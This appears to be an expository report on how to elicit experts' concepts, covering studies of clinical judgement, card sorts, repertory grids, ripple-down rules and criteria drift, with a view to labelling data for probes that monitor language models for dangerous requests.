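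For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores, the same kind of formula as a linear probe. He chose the weights to match the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the true diagnoses. He then compared the psychologist's ratings and the formula's outputs with those diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist for 86% of the psychologists. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists.

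It seems odd that a copy could beat the original. The reason is that people are inconsistent. They get tired or distracted and may rate the same patient differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg used an equation that separates this effect from the others:

accuracy of the psychologist = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the formula = G·Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well the psychologist's own formula predicts the psychologist's judgements. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures any correct insight that a weighted sum misses, such as a combination of scores that is more informative than the separate scores.

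For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying this by 0.77 gives 0.24 for the psychologist, and the extra insight adds back only about 0.05. So the psychologists knew something that their formulas missed, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than this knowledge added.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to the average didn't improve the correlation, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But neither method can remove a mistake that all the experts share, such as misreading the same score in the same way.

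A probe trained on a specialist's labels could benefit in the same way and be steadier than the specialist, but only with enough labels. On the 200 patients from one clinic, all 29 formulas beat their psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 33 patients and tested them on the rest, 62% of them did. A probe may need more labels than these formulas because it may have thousands of weights, while they had 11. Goldberg's psychologists also worked from a fixed set of scores, whereas a specialist reading a request must first decide what is relevant.

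The psychologists in Goldberg's study believed that psychosis showed up in complicated patterns across the scales, yet a plain weighted sum predicted their ratings well. This suggests they may have misjudged how they made their ratings, but it doesn't prove it, because a weighted sum can closely approximate a more complicated rule. Goldberg also didn't ask them to describe their rules, so his study doesn't directly test self-knowledge.

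Other researchers asked clinicians and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to each piece of information, then compared the answers with weights calculated from their judgements. According to Nisbett and Wilson, a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Almost all the studies also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson considered among the best evidence that people can report influences on their judgements at all. But they suspected that the experts were reciting rules from their training. They suggested testing whether a stockbroker's stated weights predicted his own judgements any better than the weights he would attribute to another stockbroker.

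### Concepts without a stable boundary

The experts discussed so far were describing steps and reasons, whereas a definition has to sort cases its author hasn't seen. Laboratory studies of concept learning come closer to the task of defining a concept. In Smoke's 1932 experiments, which Ericsson and Simon discuss, people learned to pick out examples of an artificial concept and then described it. Of those who had learned the concept, 20% to 25% gave a defective description, usually one that covered too much. Yet they could almost always draw two correct examples from memory.

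In the 1970s another psychologist named Wilson measured how much a written description leaves out. People wrote down their rule for a concept they were learning and sorted a set of test cases. A week later they sorted the cases again using only what they had written. Other people, who had never seen the concept, also sorted the cases from the written rules. The writers' second sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorts than with their own first sorts. This suggests that the writers had originally known something they hadn't written down, and had forgotten it a week later. The loss was modest, and all the sorts agreed fairly well. But a developer who goes back to an expert later to ask what a sentence in the definition meant may find that the expert no longer remembers.

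Both experiments used concepts for which the experimenter had an answer key, which everyday concepts lack. In 1978 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 people whether various things belonged to common categories. People agreed about typical members and clearly unrelated things, but disagreed about cases in between. Sixteen said that a stroke is a disease and 14 said it isn't, and they divided 16 to 14 on whether a pumpkin is a fruit. When McCloskey and Glucksberg repeated the questions a month later, 11 people had changed their minds about the stroke and eight about the pumpkin.

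This is a problem for classical definitions, which list necessary and sufficient conditions. A case falls under the concept if and only if it meets all of them, so the definition always gives the same answer for the same case. Whether it includes or excludes strokes, it will contradict the answers of at least 14 of the 30 people in the first session. Even if each person had their own fixed definition, it could match only one of the two answers from each of the 11 who changed their minds, so at most 49 of the 60 answers could fit.

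Botanists count a pumpkin as a fruit because it grows from a flower and contains the seeds, but a cook who calls it a vegetable isn't making a mistake about botany. The botanical definition is precise because botanists settled on one that suited their purposes, and it would be a poor guide to what ordinary speakers mean. It therefore doesn't show that the ordinary meaning of "fruit" has a sharp boundary that most people don't know.

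McCloskey and Glucksberg didn't test specialists judging cases in their own field, and training might make the answers more stable. Measuring agreement among the experts would show whether it does. If experts waver on borderline requests, better interviewing won't uncover a rule that fits all their verdicts. Someone will have to choose where to draw the line, and that choice will sometimes contradict some experts' judgements. This problem mostly affects near misses, where Schwarz found that probes most needed good labels.

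### The chick sexers

Despite these results, putting expert perception into words can be worthwhile, and chick sexing is the best-known example. Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professionals squeeze open the vent under the tail, glance inside and decide. They can sort about a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, and the skill was reputed to take years of practice to learn.

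In 1987 the vision researchers Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar published a study of chick sexing. They worked with Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, to write a short instruction that told people where to look for one small structure and how to interpret its shape. The chick was male if the structure bulged outwards and female if it was flat or sunken.

Novices judged about 60% of 18 photographs correctly, not much better than chance. After reading the instruction, they got 84% right, while a group of professionals scored about 72% on the same photographs. The instruction clearly conveyed much of what makes the judgement possible, though this doesn't show that a minute's reading can replace years of work. The photographs included rare and difficult types, and professionals normally handle a live bird.

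Several things made this concept easier to state than most. The useful information was in one place, and the difference was a simple contrast in shape that novices could see and name once they knew where to look. Carlson also had help finding the right description from partners who studied how people recognise shapes. Finally, a chick's sex doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of its photograph, so the researchers could check whether the instruction worked.

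Judgements about dangerous requests are harder to analyse than chick sexing, because there is no known correct answer to check them against and the danger may depend on how several harmless-looking details fit together. Some parts of the judgement may still rest on features as simple as the shape of the structure that distinguishes male from female chicks. An expert's failure to name such a feature isn't good evidence that it doesn't exist, since generations of chick sexers had learned by practice what Biederman and Shiffrar later described in a few sentences.

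## Which methods draw out an expert's concepts, and how have they performed?

Carlson had partners who decided what to ask him and what to do with his answers. A developer could instead ask a specialist to write a definition alone. Gavrilova and Andreeva argue in *Knowledge elicitation techniques in a knowledge management context* that this works only if the expert has the motivation, opportunity and ability to put knowledge into words. They recommend giving the job to an analyst, their term for a knowledge engineer, because few people have all three.

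Shadbolt divides elicitation methods into natural ones, in which experts do their work or talk about it, and contrived ones, in which they do an unfamiliar task, such as sorting cards. Experts tend to be suspicious of the contrived methods. But these methods require many small judgements and few explanations, which is an advantage because explanations are the least reliable information experts give.

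### Structured interviews

In a structured interview, the engineer plans the questions in advance. Shadbolt recommends starting with a ten-minute outline of the task that covers the possible outcomes, the factors that affect the choice between them, and the main rules that connect those factors to the outcomes. The engineer then asks when each rule applies and when it doesn't, until the expert has nothing to add.

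The engineer keeps to a short list of questions. He or she asks "Why would you do that?" to turn a statement into a rule, "Is that always the case?" to test how general the rule is, and about an unusual case to bring in exceptions. In the interview about plutonic rocks, the geologist had just explained what coarse and fine grains mean when the engineer asked whether there were any alternatives. The geologist then described glasses, which cool so fast that they have no visible structure. He already knew about them but hadn't mentioned them until a routine question prompted him.

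This method produces a transcript of rules and some of their exceptions, which is fairly easy to analyse. It misses whatever the expert can't verbalise, and it has no built-in check for invented reasons. Some engineers add a step called teachback, in which they explain the knowledge back to the expert, who corrects them. Teachback catches misunderstandings, but an expert who believes her own mistaken account will approve it.

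Some experts also interview better than others. Shadbolt describes three types. "Academics" see their field as logically organised and are used to explaining it, "practitioners" think in terms of the cases they handle every day, and "samurai" simply perform. An academic may give the most fluent interview but feel obliged to tell a consistent story, and may be remote from everyday problems. A practitioner may have a limited grasp of theory, so an engineer will probably learn more by asking about cases.

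### Thinking aloud

In protocol analysis, the expert works on a problem and describes what they are doing while the engineer records it. The engineer then breaks the transcript into pieces and looks for steps and rules. In some versions, a second expert provides the commentary, or the expert comments afterwards on a recording. Ericsson and Simon's findings favour live commentary.

Shadbolt prints part of one transcript, in which a geologist examines a specimen. He notices the coarse grain and the big crystals, then says that it is Shap granite: "I know it just because everybody's seen SHAP GRANITE". After identifying the rock, he describes the cleavage, holds the specimen up to the window to find the quartz, and points out small black flakes of biotite. By his own account, he knew the rock because it is a standard teaching specimen, so an engineer who turned his careful description into a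 rule would record features that may have had little to do with how he recognised it.

Think-aloud sessions are good for finding out the order in which experts do things and for checking whether they do what they say they do. The sessions are tiring, and an expert can get through only a few problems, so the choice of problems matters a great deal and it is hard to draw general principles from the results. Talking can also interfere with the task, just as drivers get worse if they consciously monitor every gear change.

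A related method, the limited information task, resembles twenty questions. The engineer has a problem in mind, tells the expert almost nothing, and answers the expert's questions tersely. In Shadbolt's example, a specialist in lighting for factory inspections asked about the industry, the size of the object, how many surfaces to inspect and what the fault looked like. The answers described half-inch pencil marks on dark, unfinished wood, which the specialist recognised as a contrast problem.

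The engineer learns which facts the expert wants and in what order. If a biosecurity expert always asks first who is making the request, for example, the expert is relying on something that a monitor usually can't observe. The main drawbacks are that the engineer needs to know the field well enough to answer sensibly, and that each scenario covers only one case.

### Questions about a real incident

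Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, and researchers have used it in firefighting, military planning and acute medical care. The expert first recounts an incident they experienced in which a decision mattered. The engineer then goes back through the incident with them three times. On the first pass, they establish a timeline and identify the points at which the expert made decisions. On the second, the engineer asks for more detail, especially about cues, such as what the expert was seeing, hearing or smelling. On the third, the engineer asks what-if questions, such as how a novice might have acted or what the expert would have done if a key feature had been different. A session lasts about two hours, according to Shadbolt.

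The what-if questions are the most relevant to defining a concept. In each one, the interviewer changes a single detail of the real case to create a near miss, then asks the expert whether the decision would change. These pairs of cases resemble the matched requests that helped Schwarz's probes. But the expert's answers are predictions about situations that never happened, and Ericsson and Simon had little confidence in such reports. The expert's account of the real incident is more reliable, though it depends on memories that may be years old.

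The best-known result comes from neonatal intensive care, where experienced nurses sometimes sense that a premature baby has an infection before tests confirm it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method to find out what the nurses were noticing. Of the 70 cues they collected, 25 didn't appear in the medical literature. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) examined how nurses assess babies at risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, another life-threatening disease. It also drew out knowledge missing from the nursing texts of the time, including experienced nurses' strategies.

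These findings suggest that experts do more than repeat their textbooks, but the researchers measured only whether the knowledge was new. A cue that no textbook mentions could be a discovery or a shared mistake, and the only way to tell is to check whether babies who show it turn out to be ill more often. The evidence is also limited. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found 11 articles from eight studies.

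The method has practical limits. Busy people merge similar incidents in memory, and may tell a good story but become confused when the engineer asks for a timeline. When a team splits up a task, its members may never learn whether their own parts of the judgement were right. The expert also needs to have handled relevant incidents. Security analysts deal with real attacks, but many biosecurity experts have probably never handled a case where someone tried to get dangerous help from a language model.

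### Card sorts and ladders

In a card sort, the engineer writes the names of things in the field on cards. The expert sorts the cards into piles, names the piles, then shuffles the cards and sorts them again on a different basis. In Shadbolt's example, a geologist sorted 18 igneous rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, where the rock formed, olivine, quartz, silica and density. An engineer can derive rules directly from the results. The rule for andesite has seven conditions, and Shadbolt notes that many conditions in such rules may be redundant.

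A card sort is quick and easy to analyse, and it shows gaps in the expert's distinctions that an interview transcript does not. The geologist put dunite, lherzolite and peridotite in the same pile in all seven sorts. None of the distinctions he had named separated these rocks, so the engineer would know to ask what else does. But experts may oversimplify to make each card fit a pile, or let the meaning of a distinction drift during the session. The table also lists rhyolite as coarse-grained, although geologists describe it as fine-grained. This could be the expert's slip or a typing error, and either would end up in the rules.

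In laddering, the expert and the engineer build a diagram of the field together. Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues describe it in *Laddering* as a structured questioning technique that establishes a hierarchy of concepts. The engineer moves down the hierarchy by asking for examples of a category, across by asking for alternatives, and up by asking what several things have in common. The engineer also asks for the key difference between neighbouring concepts. When Shadbolt's engineer asked how dolerite differs from granodiorite, the geologist said the key difference was how much quartz the rock contains.

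The key-difference question is very close to what a developer needs to know about two nearly identical requests. Laddering's weakness is that the concepts may not form a neat hierarchy, and the engineer has to decide how to draw them. For example, grain size could be a way to divide rocks into classes or just a property of each rock.

Shadbolt's two examples give different grain sizes for the same three rocks. In the card sort, dacite is fine-grained, microgranite is medium and granodiorite is coarse. In the laddering session, microgranite is fine-grained and the other two are medium. Shadbolt doesn't say whether the same geologist took part in both, so either one geologist's classification changed with the method or two geologists disagreed about a property visible in the rock. A developer who had run only one of the sessions would not have known that the classification was in doubt.

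### A repertory grid, worked through

The psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s to study personality. Knowledge engineers later adopted it to draw out the distinctions an expert uses without having to ask for a list. The engineer presents three cases and asks which two are alike and how the third differs. The answer is a contrast with two ends, such as small and large, which Kelly called a construct. The expert rates every case on that construct, then moves on to another three cases.

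Suppose an astronomer is comparing six planets. The engineer first offers Mercury, Earth and Jupiter, and the astronomer says that Mercury and Earth are small while Jupiter is large. With Earth, Mars and Neptune, the first two are near the sun and Neptune is far away. With Mercury, Earth and Saturn, it is Mercury that stands out, because it spins slowly. With Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, Mars has few moons and the others have many. The astronomer then rates all six planets from 1 to 5 on each contrast:

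| Contrast (1 to 5) | Mercury | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Near the sun to far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Slow spin to fast spin | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Few moons to many | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

To see which planets the astronomer treats as alike, the engineer adds up the differences between their ratings. Two planets can differ by at most 4 on each of the four contrasts, or 16 in total, so

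similarity = 1 − (sum of the differences) / 16

Jupiter and Saturn differ by one point, which makes them 94% similar. Earth and Mars are also 94% similar, while Earth and Jupiter differ by 10 points and are only 38% similar. When the engineer calculates the similarity of every pair, the planets fall into two groups. Mercury, Earth and Mars are all at least 75% similar to one another, and Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune are all at least 62% similar to one another. No planet is more than 50% similar to any planet in the other group.

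The engineer now asks what Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune have in common, and the astronomer answers that they have no solid surface. The astronomer surely knew this already, but it isn't among the four contrasts, and nobody asked about it until the ratings prompted the question. The distinction also matters for new cases, because astronomers have found rocky planets larger than Earth around other stars, and a definition based on size would put some planets in the wrong group.

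Shadbolt describes a real grid of this kind, with seven contrasts and a seven-point scale. Software grouped Jupiter with Saturn at about 82% similarity and Uranus with Neptune at about 88%, then joined the two pairs at about 80%. He notes that an astronomer would recognise the four as the gas giants. The pairs also make sense, since astronomers now usually call Uranus and Neptune ice giants. The software also proposed general rules. The rule that big planets have rings and small ones don't was right in seven of eight cases.

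That rule is based on only eight planets, which shows how easy it is to read too much into a grid. The groups also depend on which cases the engineer includes and which contrasts the expert mentions. The formula counts every contrast equally, although the expert may consider one decisive. A grid is therefore more useful for finding questions than for answering them. For example, an expert might rate two requests identically on every contrast but allow only one of them, which would mean that the grid is missing a contrast.

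### Which method produces the most?

From the late 1980s, Burton, Shadbolt and their colleagues at Nottingham University ran a series of experiments to compare these methods. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, review how well the experiments worked. In the main design, each person did either an interview or a think-aloud session, followed by either a card sort or laddering. The engineers then rewrote everything as if-then rules and counted the conditions. They measured efficiency per minute:

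yield = number of conditions / (minutes with the expert + minutes of transcribing and coding)

*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared four methods with eight experts in each of two fields, flint tools and pottery. Thinking aloud was the least efficient method, despite its popularity, though it eventually produced a lot of knowledge, some of it hard to get in any other way. Card sorting and laddering did well across the series of studies.

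Thinking aloud scored low partly because the formula counts the time spent transcribing and coding. As an invented example, suppose a half-hour think-aloud session yields 40 conditions and takes 90 minutes to transcribe and code, while a half-hour card sort yields 30 conditions and takes 15 minutes to process. Thinking aloud then yields 0.33 conditions per minute (40/120) and card sorting yields 0.67 (30/45). If software cut the processing to five minutes for each method, thinking aloud would yield 1.14 and card sorting 0.86. The engineers of the 1980s did this processing by hand, but a language model can now do much of it, so their efficiency ranking may no longer hold.

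Yield also doesn't measure how much a session missed. To measure that, the researchers compared sessions with 32 geology students against a standard that the students' teachers provided, which served as the complete account. The average student covered only about 30% of it. The students misidentified very few rocks when they thought aloud, so a session with one of them left out most of the knowledge needed for a task they could do. A second experiment, with 32 geography students, broadly confirmed the result, which also fits the omission rates that later researchers found among surgeons.

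Together, the geology students covered the standard well. If each student's 30% were a random sample of it, five students would cover 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In practice, people tend to mention the same obvious things, so a developer would need more than five. Still, interviewing several experts is a fairly reliable way to fill gaps, as long as some experts mention what others leave out.

Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the series. The groups of real experts were small, and students may not approach problems the way experts do. The pattern of results differed somewhat between flint and pottery. One experiment found that showing people their own rules between sessions affected the yield, but another with three times as many people found no effect. Nearly all the tasks involved identifying, classifying or diagnosing something, which matters less here because deciding whether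 a request is dangerous is also classification.

Burton and colleagues put people who knew nothing about a field through the same procedures, and these people produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. So neither the number of rules nor how sensible they look is good evidence that they contain any expertise. A developer with no training in biology could easily be satisfied with a definition written by someone equally untrained.

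### Does more knowledge mean better knowledge?

An earlier Nottingham study, *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, 1987), used a structured interview, twenty questions and a card sort to get rules from an expert about lighting for industrial inspection. The card sort produced fewer rules than the other two methods. But when the researchers later mailed the expert the rules and asked whether she agreed with them, the share she accepted didn't clearly depend on the method.

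Two engineers separately extracted rules from the interview and from the twenty-questions session. They agreed slightly more often about the interview, and settled their differences by discussion. A smaller share of the rules from twenty questions could go into the finished program. These differences affect how easily an engineer can use the results, which may matter as much to a developer as the yield. As with teachback, the expert's approval is only weak evidence that the rules were right.

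Shadbolt also concludes from the work with this specialist that experts' opinions of a method are no guide to its value. Experts often feel they are doing badly when they sort cards, yet the results can be as good as those of an interview or better. If developers let specialists choose the method, the specialists would probably often choose interviews.

The card sort and laddering also tended to produce knowledge that the interviews and think-aloud sessions had missed. The differential access hypothesis holds that different methods reach different kinds of knowledge. Shadbolt traces it to *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, by Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues. For example, researchers claim that thinking aloud is good for learning when and how an expert uses a piece of knowledge, while a card sort shows how the expert relates concepts to one another. An engineer should therefore combine methods,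 since no single method is best in general. In 1988, *First generation expert systems* likewise advised choosing methods to suit the field, the task, the expert and the engineer.

There is good evidence for the modest form of the hypothesis, that a second method usually adds something. The evidence is weaker for lists that match each method to one kind of knowledge. In the Nottingham design, the contrived method always came second, so some of the additional knowledge might have come from talking to the expert again. But the researchers found the pattern clearly across combinations of methods, so repeated contact is less likely to be the whole explanation.

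A more demanding test of a method is whether other people can use the knowledge it draws out. A 2013 meta-analysis pooled studies comparing training based on cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that includes the critical decision method, with training whose content came from other sources. The average effect was large, with the first group scoring 0.871 standard deviations higher (Hedges's g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in that group would do better than about 81% of the second group.

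There were fairly few studies, and the effect varied substantially with the method and the kind of training. This is still the best reason to think that careful elicitation is worth the effort, because the studies measured what people learned, not how much an expert said. But it may overstate how well the methods would define concepts for a monitor, because trainees can fill gaps with common sense, ask questions and notice when an instruction makes no sense, and a probe can't. A gap that wouldn't trouble a trainee could therefore put a probe's boundary in the wrong place.

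### Language models as interviewers

Engineers have tried to automate elicitation since the 1980s. SALT, an early program, used menus to collect experts' knowledge of how to configure electromechanical systems, then turned their answers into rules. It worked only for that kind of task, and Shadbolt notes that most programs tailored to one field never got beyond the research stage. Leu and Abbass (2018), in *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods*, classify such programs separately, as software that imitates a human interviewer.

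Automating the contrived methods made little difference to the results. In *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of knowledge people gave when sorting objects, cards or labels on a screen. The 75 participants were identifying fruit, a subject on which nearly everyone is an expert. The result makes sense because a card sort follows a fixed procedure. Interviewing is harder to automate because a good follow-up question depends on what the expert has just said, and programs couldn't ask such questions well until there were language models.

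Software developers have a similar problem finding out what a client wants a new system to do. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang built a chatbot to conduct these interviews and tested it in 33 simulated ones (*LLMREI*, 2025). It made about as many interviewing mistakes as human interviewers do, obtained a large portion of the requirements, and asked questions that depended closely on earlier answers. Researchers can measure what an interviewer misses in a simulation because they know in advance what it should find out, but they have no such list for a real expert.

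Anthropic used a Claude model to interview 1,250 professionals in 2025 about how they use AI in their work. Nearly all who gave feedback felt the interview had captured their thoughts well. This shows that a model can conduct many interviews that people find acceptable, which would have been very expensive with human interviewers. But Shadbolt warns about this kind of evidence, because people can be happy with an interview that missed most of what they know.

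Li, Tamkin and colleagues ran a more informative test in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025). A language model questioned people about what they wanted in three areas: validating email addresses, recommending content and moral reasoning. It asked open-ended questions or made up borderline cases for people to judge. The researchers then measured how well a model could predict each person's decisions on new cases from the conversation. These conversations were often more informative than instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. Participants also found them less effort and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

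The borderline cases serve the same purpose as the what-if questions in the critical decision method, and a model can produce as many as needed. But the expert may simply accept the distinctions the model suggests. People with no knowledge of a field can produce plausible rules for it, so a fluent interviewer and a tired expert could probably do so too, without the transcript showing that anything was wrong.

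None of these studies, with human or automated interviewers, used the answers to train an internal monitor, so they don't show how much a better interview would improve a probe. Li and colleagues came closest, because they tested what they elicited on cases the conversation hadn't covered. But their participants were describing their own preferences, on which they had the final say, whereas a virologist can be wrong about which requests are dangerous.

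## Can experts define a concept by correcting cases?

Most elicitation methods require experts to put something into words, such as a rule, a contrast or a name for a group of sorted cards. But experts spend far more of their working time judging cases than explaining their judgments. An engineer can instead show the expert a program's verdicts on particular cases and ask for corrections. The definition then develops from the corrections, so nobody has to state it in advance.

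### Reasons that hold only in context

The approach came from GARVAN-ES1, a 1980s expert system for interpreting thyroid tests. When the program got a report wrong, its builders stored the case, changed the rules and used the stored cases to check that the change hadn't caused other errors. In *Knowledge in context*, Compton and Jansen (1988) developed this experience into a strategy for maintaining such systems.

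Compton and Jansen thought the trouble came from how people used experts' answers. They held that experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. The justification is accurate and adequate in its context but varies markedly between contexts, so problems arise when an engineer takes it out of context.

For example, a doctor explaining why a patient has a cold and not flu may say the symptoms are mild. If the alternative is hay fever, the same doctor may say the patient's eyes don't itch. Both are good answers, but "mild symptoms mean a cold" would be a very poor general rule.

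Ericsson and Simon showed that people can often report what they were attending to, so "never" is too strong, but the practical advice still holds. If an expert's reason is really a comparison between two cases, the engineer should store the comparison with the reason.

### Ripple-down rules, worked through

Ripple-down rules let experts define a concept by correcting cases. Suppose a gardener wants a program to decide which plants to bring indoors for the night. The first case is a potted lemon tree on a frosty night, and the gardener writes the rule "if the forecast is frost, bring the plant in." The program stores this case with the rule.

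The next case is a potted lavender, also on a frosty night. The program classifies it as a plant to bring in, but the gardener would leave it out. The program displays the lavender next to the stored case, the lemon tree, and the gardener has to name a feature that is true of the lavender and false of the lemon tree. "It's in a pot" won't work because both plants are in pots. The gardener answers that lavender is hardy. The program adds this as an exception to the frost rule and stores the lavender with it.

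Then comes a tray of lavender seedlings. Lavender is hardy, so the program would leave them out, but the gardener would bring them in. The difference from the stored lavender is their age, and this becomes an exception to the exception. Finally, the lemon tree comes up again on a mild night with a gale on the way. No rule applies, so the program would leave the tree out by default. The gardener disagrees and adds a separate rule. The program now contains:

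- If the forecast is frost, bring the plant in (lemon tree).
  - Except if the plant is hardy, leave it out (lavender).
    - Except if it is a seedling, bring it in (lavender seedlings).
- Otherwise, if the forecast is a gale and the plant is in a pot, bring it in (lemon tree on a mild night).

To judge a new plant, the program starts at the top and works down through the exceptions that apply. Each correction affects only the cases that reach it, so the exception for hardy plants can't change the rule about gales.

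The comparison also blocks a common kind of bad explanation, a reason that applies equally to both cases, but not a false reason that happens to separate them. If the gardener had said that lavender can stay out because its flowers are purple, the program would have accepted the rule. The mistake would have been discovered only when a case involved a purple-flowered plant that frost kills.

### Results from pathology laboratories

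Hospital pathologists used ripple-down rules to add comments to laboratory reports. One early system, PEIRS, gained over 950 rules in nine months (three or four a day). A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his normal duties and needed no programming skills or knowledge engineer. The main drawback was that he had to add duplicate rules for reports that needed several comments.

The method later became a commercial product, RippleDown. Beamtree (2023), the company that sells it, says that the software's 185 knowledge bases processed over 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011 and released 85.4% of them without manual checking. The software held back reports with patterns that it didn't recognise or that a pathologist had marked for checking.

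These figures come from a vendor, and they measure how much checking the software saved, not how often its comments were right. They do show that laboratories trusted definitions built this way with a lot of routine work. The conditions were also favourable, because a thyroid report is a short list of measurements and a pathologist can pick out the one that differs. That is harder with a free-text request.

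### Stated rules and learned rules

Ripple-down rules still require the expert to name a difference, but a program can also learn rules from the expert's verdicts alone. In an experiment first published in 1980, Michalski and Chilausky (1999) compared experts' own rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a program learned from examples.

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the system that came out of this work. It covered 17 diseases and described each plant by 41 features, such as the month and the condition of the leaves. The system had two sets of rules, one that expressed plant pathologists' own accounts of how they diagnose and one that a learning program produced from a few hundred cases pathologists had diagnosed.

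The stated rules divided the signs of a disease into significant and confirmatory ones. In simplified form,

score = 0.8 × (share of significant signs present) + 0.2 × (share of confirmatory signs present)

In one example, a plant in August has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. It shows all the significant signs of powdery mildew and half the confirmatory ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79, because its mildew should be on the lower surface. The system would offer powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative.

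The two sets of rules performed as follows on 340 cases:

| | Stated by pathologists | Learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The learned rules were much better at putting the right disease first. But the stated rules nearly always included it among the candidates, so the pathologists had mostly left out how to choose between close ones. Part of the gap may instead come from the weights, which affect the ranking, because the researchers assumed the same 0.8 and 0.2 for every disease.

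In *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) pointed out that the learning program had also started with knowledge from experts, so the contest wasn't between examples and expertise. They ran their own test in which the programs started without such knowledge. Students graded 100 imaginary lecturers based on four qualities, then wrote if-then rules to match their own grades. The researchers trained several programs on 70% of each student's grades and tested the programs and the rules on the rest.

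On a five-level grading scale, the students' rules were typically off by about 1.1 levels, compared with 0.6 for a neural network and 0.7 for a plain weighted sum. The neural network was more accurate than the rules for all 14 students who completed both parts. Most students graded the lecturers in under 20 minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules.

This comparison is more relevant than the soybean one because it measures how well people's rules match their own verdicts. But it is small, the participants weren't experts, and nobody had a chance to revise their rules after seeing the errors. Another 25 students did the grading but didn't finish the rules to their satisfaction.

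Learned rules also depend on accurate records. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) describes Edwards's attempt to check the soybean results. She couldn't reproduce them from the public data, which differed from the data in the original study. For one leaf disease, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data matched the learned rule, but a second version of the data from the researchers matched the pathologists' rule, so she couldn't tell which was right.

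In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 non-programmers built personal filters for social media by labelling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompting performed best, which looks like the reverse of the soybean result. A likely reason is that a language model fills the gaps in a description with general knowledge, which the rule programs of the 1980s didn't have. That helps less when the missing knowledge is a specialist's. Participants found it hard to refine their filters with any of the three methods, and some combined methods by putting examples into their prompts.

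### When the concept changes during labelling

All these comparisons treat the expert's verdicts as fixed, but *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) showed that they often change. As people label, their idea of what they are looking for changes, which the researchers called concept evolution. For example, someone picking out web pages about travel might accept a luggage shop and reject a similar one an hour later. A learning program can't distinguish this change of mind from a real difference between the shops.

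Their remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort the items under each label into groups, such as "luggage shops". They can then see their earlier decisions and move a whole group if they change their minds. Across five experiments, people labelled more consistently this way, and Amershi (2016) reports that they preferred it to ordinary labelling. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, but they can still be wrong.

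In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem among nine practitioners who use language models at work. The practitioners checked a model's lists of the people, companies and other entities in tweets, grading outputs as good or bad and choosing criteria for automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

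Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later accepted lists in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant had to rethink the rule about hashtags after seeing that some outputs listed "#Nike" and others just "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

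The hashtag rule also shows that people can use the same words for different rules. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one person meant that the model shouldn't list Nike at all if it appeared only as a hashtag, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. Both criteria got the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep reopening the meaning of a law. This fits the modelling view of elicitation, in which the definition doesn't exist until somebody works it out.

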